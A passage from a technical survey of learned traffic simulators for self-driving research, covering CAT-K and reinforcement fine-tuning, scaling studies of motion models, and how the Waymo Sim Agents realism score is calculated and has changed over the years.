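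With K = 1, the program always takes the most likely token, regardless of what the real driver did. The car in the example would go straight in the first two steps while the recorded car moved over. With K equal to the vocabulary size, the rollout token is always the target, so the car follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow and the method becomes ordinary training. Values in between trade off following the model's own predictions against keeping a valid target.

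At each step, CAT-K picks whichever of the top-K tokens keeps the rollout closest to the recording. Searching all the possible rollouts for the closest one would be ideal, but with K = 32 and 16 steps there are about 10²⁴ of them. CAT-K needs a model that is already fairly good, because the real driver's choice has to be among the K likeliest tokens, so Zhang, Karkus and colleagues use it only after ordinary training.

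### How much CAT-K improves realism

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues compared the remedies by training the same pretrained SMART model further in different ways, each for five passes through the data, and scoring the results on 880 Waymo scenes.

| Further training | Realism score | minADE, m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 | 1.315 |
| Ordinary training | 0.7590 | 1.304 |
| Trajeglish's noise | 0.7562 | 1.346 |
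| SMART's noise | 0.7556 | 1.318 |
| Random rollouts from the top 5 tokens | 0.6478 | 1.880 |
| The same, without rollouts far from the recording | 0.6860 | 1.763 |
| Always the likeliest token (K = 1) | 0.6361 | 1.870 |
| CAT-K, K = 5 | 0.7423 | 1.468 |
| CAT-K, K = 16 | 0.7604 | 1.337 |
| CAT-K, K = 32 | 0.7616 | 1.311 |
| CAT-K, K = 64 | 0.7602 | 1.303 |

The clearest result is that unsteered rollouts lowered the score by about 0.11. CAT-K's advantage over ordinary training is only 0.0026. Ahmadi and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.0003 for scores on the full set of 44,097 validation scenes, which implies roughly 0.002 for a sample of 880. The difference between models is more certain than that because they ran on the same scenes, but the exact ranking of the better values of K is still unreliable.

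Later results confirm a small gain. When Ahmadi and colleagues applied CAT-K to their own SMART model, the score rose from 0.7769 to 0.7810 after half a pass through the data, then fell to 0.7798 after five passes. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured a rise from 0.7654 to 0.7669, averaged over five runs.

CAT-K became known because a SMART model with 7 million parameters, trained with it, overtook one with 102 million, scoring 0.7702 to 0.7614 on the benchmark's test set. But Zhang, Karkus and colleagues had also searched for better training settings. These raised the small model's score by 0.0080, from the published 0.7591 to 0.7671, which was above the large model's score before any CAT-K training. CAT-K then added 0.0031, slightly more than the 0.0023 that separated the published small and large models. Nobody retuned the large model in the same way, so the comparison is weak evidence on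 whether CAT-K can make up for a model's smaller size.

The method takes longer per pass because the network has to run the steps one after another. Ten passes took about 25 hours on eight high-end graphics cards.

CAT-K also works without a vocabulary. For a planner that controls only the self-driving car, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues replaced SMART's tokens with a mixture of 16 bell curves and let the program choose among the K most likely curves. With K = 3, the collision rate fell by 25.7%, from 0.0568 to 0.0422, and the off-road rate fell by 33.9%, from 0.0053 to 0.0035. In a test of 880 scenes, collisions would fall from about 50 to 37 and departures from the road from about five to three, so the off-road percentage is based on very few events.

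Simpler methods reduced the planner's collisions about as much. Random rollouts from the three most likely curves, excluding those far from the recording, gave a collision rate of 0.0409 but raised the off-road rate to 0.0076. The self-driving car has fewer reasonable options than a crowd of drivers and pedestrians, which probably explains why unsteered rollouts did less harm here and why a small K worked best.

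Forecasters that output positions directly can use other forms of closed-loop training. *Rectify, Don't Regret* lets the model drift freely, then trains its predictions against the original recorded future, alongside ordinary examples. Another option is to make the whole simulation differentiable, so that training can trace a late error back to the step that caused it. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that information from later steps can then leak into earlier predictions, and the network can learn a shortcut. *Rectify, Don't Regret* cuts the link that lets training trace errors across steps, and found that its model then performed better when it replanned more often than in training.

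### Rewarding whole rollouts

CAT-K makes the model better at returning to the recorded path, but its loss doesn't penalize a token that causes a collision more than any other wrong token. A collision is also a yes-or-no outcome, so it provides no gradient for training the model to avoid it. Reinforcement learning can penalize collisions without that gradient. The program samples rollouts, gives each a reward, and raises the probabilities of the tokens in rollouts that scored better than expected while lowering those in rollouts that scored worse.

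*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) applies this to SMART to produce SMART-R1. The model goes through ordinary training, then CAT-K, then reinforcement learning, then CAT-K again. The reward r is the benchmark's own realism score for the simulated scene. Subtracting a fixed threshold of 0.77, roughly the model's average score, gives the advantage A = r − 0.77. Training makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, as with a score of 0.80 (A = 0.03), and less likely if it is negative, as with a score of 0.70 (A = −0.07).

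Let p be the probability the model gives to a token, p̄ a frozen copy of that number, and q the probability under the model as it was before this stage. The loss for each token is

L = −[(p/p̄) A − βD], with D = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

The ratio p/p̄ always equals 1, but its gradient is the gradient of ln p, so minimising the loss raises p when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative. D penalises moving away from the earlier model. If q is 0.3, D is 0.09 when p has fallen to 0.2 and 3.2 when p has fallen to 0.05. With β = 0.04, the weighted penalty βD is about 0.004 in the first case, which is small beside an advantage of 0.03, and about 0.13 in the second, which outweighs it.

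The penalty is meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from the recordings while it is trained to increase the reward. Making β ten times smaller lowered the score from 0.7740 to 0.7732, and making it ten times larger lowered it to 0.7724. The second round of CAT-K has the same purpose as the penalty. On a 2% sample of the validation scenes, the score was 0.7725 after ordinary training, 0.7734 after CAT-K, 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final round. Two rounds of CAT-K without reinforcement learning gave 0.7730. Each gain from one stage to the next is smaller than the likely sampling error for so few scenes, so the results only weakly support this order of stages.

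Results on the full test set are more reliable, but they are not comparable with the 0.7702 above because Waymo had changed how it calculated the score by then.

| Score | Ordinary training | After CAT-K | SMART-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (overall) | 0.7814 | 0.7846 | 0.7858 |
| Speed | 0.3719 | 0.3868 | 0.3867 |
| Collisions | 0.9693 | 0.9702 | 0.9709 |
| Leaving the road | 0.9501 | 0.9524 | 0.9554 |
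| Running red lights | 0.9809 | 0.9805 | 0.9817 |

CAT-K accounts for 0.0032 of the improvement and the later stages for 0.0012. More than half of that 0.0012 comes from better road-keeping, which has a weight of a quarter in the overall score.

The update rule seems to matter more than the decision to use reinforcement learning. Pei and colleagues applied three standard algorithms from language-model training to the CAT-K model, and all three lowered its score of 0.7734, PPO to 0.7611, DPO to 0.7682 and GRPO to 0.7701. They attribute the drops to PPO's instability and to DPO's and GRPO's reliance on comparing sampled rollouts.

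Part of the difficulty is the reward. The benchmark gives one score to a set of 32 rollouts, which doesn't show which of them deserve credit. Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by leaving out one rollout at a time. If M₋ᵢ is the score of the set without rollout i, that rollout's reward is

Rᵢ = (average of all the M₋ⱼ) − M₋ᵢ

Suppose four rollouts have leave-one-out scores of 0.78, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.75. Subtracting each score from the average, 0.77, gives rewards of −0.01, 0, −0.01 and +0.02. The fourth rollout gets the highest reward because the set scores lowest without it. On the full validation set, this reward raised the realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7830, while scoring each rollout alone raised it to 0.7821. In a direct comparison from the same starting model, reinforcement learning was only marginally better than CAT-K, peaking at 0.7818 compared with 0.7810.

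### R1Sim

R1Sim, the model in the paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, starts from a finished SMART or CAT-K model and trains for a single pass. Its reward comes at every step instead of at the end:

r = (−1 if the agent is colliding, otherwise +1) × exp(−α × distance from the recorded position)

Multiplying the two parts shrinks both penalties and rewards as the car moves away from the recorded path. With α at 1 per metre, for example, the penalty for a collision is 1 on the path but only 0.05 at 3 m from it. Safe driving 3 m from the path also earns only 0.05. The paper presents the method as a way to discover good behaviour that the recording lacks, yet such behaviour earns little reward.

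R1Sim uses a modified form of GRPO. It samples 32 rollouts of a scene and calculates a token's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward at the same step. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Wang, Chen and colleagues leave this out because they found the estimates unreliable. The update stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

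They measured each part on validation scenes, averaging five runs:

| Version | Realism score |
|---|---|
| SMART, sampling from the 32 likeliest tokens | 0.7654 |
| With sampling adjusted to uncertainty | 0.7670 |
| With standard GRPO | 0.7619 |
| With modified GRPO | 0.7675 |
| With adjusted sampling and modified GRPO | 0.7683 |

The form of the reward also affected the result. Multiplying the collision and distance terms gave 0.7683, adding them gave 0.7644, and using a single reward at the end of the rollout gave 0.7635.

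SMART's reported test score rose from 0.7591 to 0.7675 with R1Sim. Most of that gain probably isn't due to R1Sim, because 0.7591 is the original model's published score, and the paper's own version of SMART already scored 0.7654 on validation scenes. When R1Sim started from a CAT-K model, the score rose only from 0.7687 to 0.7688, so R1Sim appears to fix largely the same problem as CAT-K.

### What the rewards may remove

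Using the benchmark's score as the reward makes that score weaker evidence, since a model can improve it by exploiting its flaws. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is only a proxy for realism. A second worry is that a penalty for collisions may produce traffic that is safer than real traffic, or less varied. Ahmadi and colleagues compared different rewards on the same SMART model:

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions, % | Off-road, % | Average distance from recording, m | Closest of 32 rollouts, m |
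|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7769 | 5.67 | 15.14 | 2.59 | 1.30 |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53 | 14.71 | 2.55 | 1.31 |
| Avoiding collisions and leaving the road | 0.7769 | 4.51 | 13.95 | 2.62 | 1.36 |
| The same, plus closeness to the recording | 0.7788 | 4.93 | 14.73 | 2.39 | 1.32 |

Rewarding safety alone made the traffic safer but lowered the realism score on the full validation set from 0.7804 to 0.7786. Rewarding realism reduced collisions by the same amount and raised the score, so a designer who wants fewer false crashes doesn't need a separate penalty for them.

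The last row of the table shows signs of narrowing. The average rollout moved 20 cm closer to the recording, but the closest of the 32 moved 2 cm further away, as one would expect if the rollouts had become more alike. With the realism reward, the same two changes were only 4 cm and 1 cm.

The training objective can itself narrow the range of behaviour a model produces. Hwang and colleagues describe one remedy for covariate shift as minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_model/p_data) over the model's own rollouts. At a junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right, a model that always turns left has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69. The divergence is infinite if the model sometimes drives where no human would. It therefore penalises a model much more for adding unrealistic behaviour than for leaving out realistic behaviour. Ordinary cross-entropy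 does the opposite, because its loss is infinite when a real driver does something the model gave zero probability. Hwang and colleagues include an entropy term in their own method to encourage variety.

Pei and colleagues argue that SMART-R1 still produces varied behavior. In one scene, two cars meet at a junction, and three rollouts end differently: both cars wait, the turning car gives way, or the other car does. Pei and colleagues chose these examples and did not measure variety directly. Results were mixed for the distance between the recording and the closest rollout. On the test set, this distance was smaller for SMART-R1 than for the CAT-K model (1.289 m against 1.307 m), but in the smaller experiment, reinforcement learning increased it from 1.398 m to 1.422 m.

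R1Sim's training concentrated the token probabilities on fewer options, in both easy and hard scenes. Wang, Chen and colleagues count this as progress, because the model had been most uncertain in the scenes it handled worst. The model may also have stopped doing some things that real drivers do. The realism score rose, which suggests that the lost options were mostly bad ones, but an average over thousands of scenes would barely change if rare behaviour disappeared.

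Wang, Chen and colleagues also argue that copying recordings too faithfully may preserve unsafe habits. That is a sensible concern for a planner, but a simulator should reproduce those habits. In their main example, a CAT-K car turns left across oncoming traffic and causes a crash, while the R1Sim car slows down and gives way. Real drivers sometimes misjudge that turn too. These models probably crash far more often than people do, so most of the collisions that training removes are the model's own errors. But R1Sim's collision term would still penalize collisions after the simulated rate fell to the human rate. In a scene with no recorded collision, even the realism score is highest when no rollout has one. A direct test of whether training also removes realistic mistakes would compare how often near misses and misjudged turns occur in the recordings and in rollouts from before and after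 reinforcement learning.

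## Data, model size and techniques taken from language models

CAT-K and reinforcement learning change how a model trains. Much of the progress in language models has come from a simpler change, training larger networks on more text. Several groups have tested whether the same approach improves traffic models, and whether other language-modelling techniques do too.

### What a power law predicts

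For language models, the loss falls roughly along a power law as the training data, the network or the amount of computation grows:

L(X) = a X⁻ᵇ

Here X is the quantity that grows, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Increasing X tenfold multiplies the loss by 10⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.1, this factor is 0.79, so the loss falls by 21%. The next tenfold increase cuts it by another 21%, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours of driving lowers the loss by only the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data.

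The loss can't fall to zero, because drivers aren't fully predictable. In the T-junction example, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69. Some studies therefore add a constant to the formula, or apply the formula only to the part of the loss above this minimum.

### Early signs of a data shortage

Philion and colleagues trained versions of Trajeglish with 15.4 and 35.6 million parameters on growing shares of the Waymo motion dataset. The two performed alike up to half a billion tokens, and the larger one began to do better only near the full dataset. When extra parameters don't help, it is usually because the network has too little data. Philion and colleagues count 1.5 billion motion tokens in the dataset, which is similar to the one billion used to train OpenAI's first GPT model and far fewer than the nine billion used for GPT-2. More than half of the 1.5 billion are probably repeats from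 overlapping windows.

Wu and colleagues combined the Waymo data with nuPlan and a private dataset to reach a billion tokens, and trained SMART models with 1, 7, 26 and 101 million parameters. They fitted an exponent of 0.157 for model size, so ten times as many parameters would cut the part of the loss above the floor by 30%. Four models are few for such a fit. The models' vocabularies also ranged from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which makes their losses hard to compare, because picking the right token is harder with a larger vocabulary.

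The realism results don't depend on the vocabulary in that way. Between the smallest and the largest model, the interaction score rose from 0.782 to 0.819, the map score from 0.835 to 0.872, and the score for speeds and accelerations from 0.423 to 0.457. Most of the gain in interaction came between 1 and 7 million parameters.

Token counts aren't comparable between papers. The same Waymo recordings amount to 1.5 billion tokens for Trajeglish, 0.18 billion for SMART and about 35 million for a model by Wang and colleagues, partly because Trajeglish uses shorter time steps and Wang and colleagues include fewer agents.

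### Two studies with private data

Companies with their own fleets can train on far more driving than public datasets contain. Baniodeh and colleagues used 447,000 hours, nearly 800 times as much as the public Waymo dataset. Safety drivers drove the recording cars the whole time, so those cars' recorded behaviour is all human. The study covers 84 versions of the *MotionLM* design, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, each predicting the next 11 seconds for eight agents.

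To find the best model size, they fixed a computing budget and spent it on networks of different sizes, with smaller networks training on more examples. At each budget, the loss was lowest at some intermediate size, because smaller networks had too little capacity and larger ones saw too few examples. Repeating this at seven budgets gave two more power laws, where C is the amount of computation, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of training examples:

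N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on 2.8 times as many examples. The margins of error are 0.08 and 0.06, so the model should probably grow faster than the data, but how much faster is uncertain.

For the same amount of training compute, the best motion model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so the smaller model can process about 50 times as many tokens. Its ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore roughly 2,500 times higher than the language model's. This comparison is loose because about four fifths of the tokens in each driving example describe the map and past movements, and only the rest are actions to predict.

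Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a training set must be very large to include enough unusual manoeuvres. Driving may also require less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning than language does.

The loss kept falling as computation grew, but more slowly at the largest amounts, and a power law plus a constant fitted better than a power law alone. The constant might reflect how unpredictable drivers truly are. It might also come from the data, because each 30-second recording supplied about nine overlapping examples, and the networks received only boxes, maps and traffic lights instead of camera images.

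The other large study, *DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024), comes from the self-driving company Cruise. It trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 120 million segments of human driving from the United States, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The models use *MotionLM*'s Verlet tokens and predict one agent at a time. The loss fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.102, so each tenfold increase in data reduced it by 21%.

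They estimate that lowering their best loss by another 10% would take 350 million more examples, bringing the dataset to nearly four times its current size. Lowering it by 20% would take 1.4 billion more, bringing the dataset to nearly 13 times its current size. The exponent alone gives smaller totals, 2.8 and 8.9 times the current size. The two sets of figures agree if the best model's loss was already about 3% below the fitted line.

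Larger networks helped only when there was enough data. With up to 21 million examples, model size barely affected the loss. With 42 million examples, increasing model size lowered the loss up to 12 million parameters, and with 120 million examples, up to 94 million. Even larger models did no better and eventually overfitted. The smallest training set, with 2.2 million examples, was about the size of the public Waymo dataset. This probably explains why SMART's 101-million-parameter version scored only 0.0023 higher on the Sim Agents benchmark than its 7-million-parameter version.

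| Study | Training data | Parameters | Fitted exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (SMART) | 2.2 million scenes | 1 to 101 million | Loss against model size: −0.157 |
| Huang, Wolff and colleagues (*DriveGPT*) | 120 million segments | 1.5 million to 1.4 billion | Loss against data: −0.102 |
| Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) | 541 million examples | 0.9 to 118 million | Against computation: best model size 0.63, best amount of data 0.44 |

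*DriveGPT* also gives some evidence that next-token prediction scales better than outputting a whole trajectory at once. The whole-trajectory version was more accurate below 8 million parameters, but above that size the next-token version was more accurate and kept improving up to about 100 million. Huang, Wolff and colleagues found the whole-trajectory version harder to scale and left a fuller study of it for later, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

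### Does the driving improve too?

A lower loss means better prediction of the next token, which is an open-loop task. In *DriveGPT*, the planned trajectories also improved, and data mattered much more than model size. For a model with 26 million parameters, increasing the training data from 2.2 to 120 million examples cut both the share of trajectories that hit another agent and the share that left the road by 80%. Most of the reduction came from the first tenfold increase in data. With all the data, increasing the model from 8 to 163 million parameters cut each rate by about 18%. Collisions kept falling between 94 and 163 million parameters although the loss had levelled off, so the loss doesn't capture everything that matters for driving.

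These tests were open loop. Huang, Wolff and colleagues also had the 8-million-parameter model drive a real car through dense city traffic. In one example, it steered around two double-parked vehicles and returned to its lane. They give only examples of this driving and do not compare model sizes on the road.

Baniodeh and colleagues compared model sizes in closed loop. They briefly retrained each model to follow a route and plan for one car, then ran 30-second simulations among replayed and learned agents. A run failed if the car caused a collision or if its progress was much greater or much less than the human driver's. The number of failures fell steadily as pretraining computation grew, much as the loss did. The researchers caution that the range of computation they tested is too narrow to establish a power law for driving measures.

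This is better evidence that scaling makes driving more humanlike than a forecasting score would be, but it applies to a planner. Ten times a second, the planner sampled 128 rollouts and followed the one closest on average to the rest, with a bonus for progress. This discards unusual rollouts, which a traffic simulator can't do, so scaling may improve simulated traffic less.

Earlier studies often found that models with good open-loop scores drove badly in closed loop. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale. A lower loss is therefore a good sign of better closed-loop driving when two models differ only in size and training, but a much weaker one when they differ in design.

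### Five techniques tested on the same task

In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, Wang and colleagues tested five techniques taken from language models on the Sim Agents task. Their standard model has 5.3 million parameters and generates tokens for at most eight agents per scene. Nearly all the results below come from a local sample of validation scenes, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

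| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MotionLM*'s tokens instead of SMART's | Average distance from recording | 3.53 m | 3.20 m |
| The same, with axes aligned to each agent | Average distance from recording | 3.20 m | 3.13 m |
| Standard position encoding for text | Off-road rate | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Encoding of location and heading | Off-road rate | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, with the map in one shared frame | Off-road rate | 19.8% | 17.5% |
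| Ten times as many recordings (3.7 million parameters) | Validation loss | 1.65 | 1.51 |
| More ordinary training on scenes where the model crashed | Realism score | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Reinforcement learning with REINFORCE | Realism score | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Reinforcement learning with A2C | Realism score | 0.724 | 0.703 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Realism score | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| Drawing extra rollouts and rejecting unsafe ones | Realism score | 0.724 | 0.758 |

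**Position encoding** needed the most changes. A transformer has no built-in way to track the order of its inputs, so language models add information about each word's place in the sequence. Cars and lanes have no natural order, and numbering them made the model leave the road slightly more often but collide slightly less.

Rotary encoding, a newer method for text, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the network compares a query with a key, the angles affect the result only through their difference. For example, at 0.1 radians per metre, a car at 12 m and a crossing at 20 m differ by 0.8 radians, and so do a car at 112 m and a crossing at 120 m. DRoPE extends this method to x, y and heading.

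DRoPE helped, but most straight pieces of lane still look the same when the program describes each one in its own coordinates. The rotation affects which pieces the network attends to, but not the values it then adds, so those values carry little information about where a lane is. Wang and colleagues fixed this by describing the whole map in the self-driving car's frame while keeping the rotation, which gave the lowest off-road rate.

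The pre-training method used for language models worked unchanged, as far as the data allowed. Wang and colleagues also made eight training examples from each recording by starting the prediction at eight different moments. This lowered the validation loss of the model with 3.7 million parameters only from 1.51 to 1.48, a much smaller improvement than they got from ten times as many real recordings. A model with 11.6 million parameters overfitted even with the extra examples. Its training loss fell to 1.37, but its validation loss was 1.49, slightly worse than the 1.48 of the models with 3.7 and 5.3 million parameters.

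In language models, **post-training** is the stage after next-token training. Further ordinary training on the scenes where the model had crashed had almost no effect, probably because it was again learning from recorded states rather than from its own mistakes.

REINFORCE and A2C, two older reinforcement-learning algorithms, cut collisions from 12.4% to 8.7% and 7.5%, but made the traffic less realistic. The closest rollout's distance from the recording grew from 1.32 m to more than 2 m, while the average distance stayed about the same, a sign that the rollouts had become too alike. GRPO worked better, cutting collisions to 9.3% and slightly raising realism, because Wang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model and a reward for variety. In the studies of SMART-R1 and R1Sim, standard GRPO lowered the realism score, so its benefit seems to depend on these additions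 and perhaps on starting from a weaker model.

**Test-time computation** gave the largest gain in realism. The program generates many more rollouts than it needs and rejects those that hit something or leave the road. This reduced the off-road rate from 15.3% to 5.2%, but the collision rate only from 12.4% to 11.5%. It also increased the time needed to produce 32 rollouts from 0.7 to 7.6 seconds. Grouping the remaining rollouts and keeping one representative of each group added only 0.001 to the realism score and took another 3.7 seconds.

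This kind of filtering suits a planner, which can compare possible futures and choose a safe one, but not a simulator that has to react to software under test. The program can reject a rollout only after all eight seconds are complete, and by then the tested car has already responded to the other agents' moves. Filtering also removes realistic crashes along with unrealistic ones.

To test extra sampling in forecasting, Baniodeh and colleagues drew between 8 and 1,024 rollouts from models of three sizes and grouped them into six predictions. Drawing more rollouts let a small model match a larger one up to a point, after which the larger model gave better predictions for the same computation.

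Wang and colleagues' model combined the best version of each technique and scored 0.778 on the benchmark's test set. The techniques improved the model a good deal, but SMART with CAT-K, which had learned from its own rollouts, scored 0.785 at the time.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike words, motion tokens have physical distances between them, so "forward 5.0 m" and "forward 5.1 m" are nearly interchangeable. A network can learn some of these relationships from data. Philion and colleagues found that Trajeglish had learned similar lists of numbers to represent similar movements. Supplying the distances directly still helps, as the gain from TrajTok's distance-based smoothing shows. Distance also makes token accuracy hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' model picked the recorded token 46% of the time, but many of its other choices may have been only centimetres away.

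One traffic recording contains examples from many drivers at once, whereas a text is a single sequence. Baniodeh and colleagues tested how useful those examples are by training models without the recording car's own trajectories and then having them predict that car. Ten miles of observing other agents were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. But the observed agents were all near a Waymo car, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

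Traffic models need much less history than language models, which can use text from thousands of tokens earlier. Philion and colleagues found that predictions for vehicles improved with up to about two seconds of history, or 20 tokens, and that predictions for pedestrians and cyclists needed less. Methods for handling very long texts are therefore unlikely to help much with simulating a few seconds of traffic.

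Driving researchers have less data than language researchers mainly because they lack access to private driving logs. At Trajeglish's rate of 1.2 million tokens an hour, matching GPT-2's nine billion tokens would take 7,500 hours of driving, 13 times the public Waymo dataset. Waymo's private 447,000 hours would yield more than 500 billion. Researchers outside companies with such data can't repeat the largest experiments, and the models they compare on the public benchmark are in the range where *DriveGPT* found little benefit from more parameters.

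Private data may not help much on the public benchmarks, because companies use different sensors and define map features differently. When Huang, Wolff and colleagues trained a model on their 120 million segments before training it on Waymo's data, the average error of its closest prediction fell by less than 1%, from 0.528 m to 0.524 m, and its miss rate fell by about 3%.

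## How realism is measured

Most of the comparisons so far use the realism score of the Sim Agents benchmark. Many of the differences between models are only a few thousandths, so it matters what the score includes and leaves out.

### Why not use distance or collisions?

The simplest measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance between simulated and logged positions, averaged over time and over the rollouts. It counts any departure from the recorded future as error, so a car that drives naturally but takes the other turn at a junction can be tens of metres off. In the first Sim Agents challenge, held in 2023, the winning entry, MVTE, had an ADE of 3.86 m, while the lower-placed MTR+++ had 2.13 m. Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE, the ADE of the closest of the 32 rollouts, tended to have higher realism scores. But the other 31 rollouts could be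 absurd without affecting minADE.

A collision rate has a different weakness. As Montali and colleagues point out, traffic that stands still never crashes.

Another approach compares simulated and recorded traffic as a whole, for example by the distribution of speeds over the entire dataset. Montali and colleagues found such comparisons rather insensitive. A simulator could match the overall distribution of speeds even if its cars drove too fast in queues and too slowly on empty roads.

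### From 32 rollouts to one number

Waymo's *Sim Agents* page calls a simulator realistic when its futures have the same distribution as real ones. Nobody can compare the two distributions directly, because each recorded scene has only one future. The benchmark instead measures how likely that future is, judging by the simulated ones:

1. The model receives one second of history and the map. It generates 32 futures of eight seconds each for all the agents present at the start.
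2. A program measures ten features of the agents' behaviour. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. Three describe interactions: whether the agent collides, its distance to the nearest other agent, and its time to collision if speeds stay constant. Three describe its relation to the map: whether it leaves the drivable area, its distance to the road edge, and whether it runs a red light.
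3. For each agent and feature, the program sorts the values from the 32 rollouts into the buckets of a histogram.
4. It finds the bucket that contains the logged value. The share of simulated values in that bucket is the likelihood of the logged value.
5. It averages the likelihoods for each feature, then combines the features in a weighted average.

The collision feature has one value per rollout. Suppose the logged car doesn't collide, but the simulated one does in 3 of the 32 rollouts. The likelihood of the logged outcome is about 29/32, or 0.91. If the logged car had collided, the likelihood would have been about 3/32, or 0.09. The program adds a small amount to each bucket's count (0.1 in the 2023 version), so an outcome that occurs in none of the 32 rollouts gets a likelihood of about 0.003 instead of zero.

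Speed has a value at each of the 80 time steps. The program pools them, which gives a histogram of 32 × 80 = 2,560 simulated values per agent. It then looks up the likelihood p(xₜ) of the logged speed at each step and combines the results:

m = exp[(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ)]

where T is the number of steps with a valid recording. Say a real car drives at a steady 10 m/s for four seconds and then waits for four, ignoring the moment of braking. If all 32 rollouts copy it exactly, half the simulated values fall in the 10 m/s bucket and half in the zero bucket. Every logged value has a likelihood of 0.5, so m is 0.5. If the simulated cars spend 90% of the time moving, m drops to √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

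Montali and colleagues chose pooling so that a model wouldn't have to reproduce each action at exactly the recorded moment. As a result, even a perfect copy of the recording scores well below 1.

The benchmark tests only part of what a simulator has to do, leaving out road users who arrive after the start. According to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, it also scores only some of the agents, favouring those with a long enough valid recording. More importantly, entrants upload finished trajectories, not software, and their own model also drives the self-driving car. The rules require that someone could swap in a different driver for that car, and staff check this by reading code and papers, according to the 2024 edition of Waymo's *Sim Agents* page. But nobody makes the swap, so the score is not direct evidence of how the traffic reacts to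 unfamiliar software. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries against planners that the entrants don't control.

### Weights and reference scores

Pei and colleagues list the weights in the 2025 version. The table shows them beside feature scores from the 2023 test set, which Montali and colleagues calculated after Waymo's first correction. In the constant-velocity baseline, every agent keeps its last recorded speed and heading. The last column gives the scores for 32 copies of the real future.

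| Feature | Weight in 2025 | Constant velocity | Best 2023 entry | Copied recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.222 | 0.330 |
| Turning rate | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.535 | 0.563 |
| Change in turning rate | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 |
| Distance to nearest agent | 0.10 | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
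| Time to collision | 0.10 | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 |
| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.713 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | – | – | – |
| Overall (2023 weights) | | 0.287 | 0.645 | 0.722 |

Montali and colleagues treat the copied recording's score of 0.722 as a practical upper bound. For pooled features such as speed, this has a mathematical basis, because the average log-likelihood of a set of values is highest under the histogram of those same values. But the copy also contains the future that actually happened, an advantage no simulator can have. At a T-junction where half the drivers turn each way, a perfect simulator would turn the opposite way from the real driver in half its rollouts. It would score lower than the copy by an unknown amount, so part of the gap between a good model and the copy doesn't come from flaws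 in the model.

The score rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied rollouts from the forecaster Wayformer scored 11% higher than 32 repeats of its most likely rollout.

### Why scores from different years don't compare

Waymo has changed the calculation three times:

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | More accurate detection of collisions and departures from the road |
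| March 2024 | Smoother estimates of speed and acceleration; rounded capsules instead of boxes in collision checks; better handling of overpasses; new histogram buckets |
| 2025 | Red-light feature added; time to collision measured for vehicles only |

Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page keeps the results from before 5 December 2023, which decided that year's competition. Montali and colleagues' figures for the validation scenes appear to use the original version of the metric. Constant velocity scored 0.237 on those scenes and 0.287 on the test scenes after the correction, while copied recordings fell from 0.766 to 0.722. Almost all of that fall came from one feature, the distance to the nearest agent, whose score dropped from 0.973 to 0.485.

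The weights have changed too. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road each counted twice as much as any other feature, and together they made up about 36% of the total. They now make up 50%. Applying the 2025 weights, without the red-light feature, to the feature scores in the table above would raise the score for the same driving from 0.645 to about 0.73 for the best 2023 entry and from 0.722 to about 0.81 for the copied recording.

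*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator that follows hand-written rules and has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. This score uses the 2024 version of the metric, so comparing it with the 0.645 of the best learned model of 2023 doesn't establish that hand-written rules produce more realistic traffic than learned models.

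Reimplementations of the metric add a further complication, because only scores from the same version, code and scenes are safe to compare. PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark* page describes a version that runs 30 to 100 times faster, built for an open-source driving simulator. This version gives a small SMART model trained with CAT-K a score of 0.805 on 229 scenes without labelling errors and 0.795 on 10,000 scenes. The published score for such a model on Waymo's own 2024 test was 0.7702.

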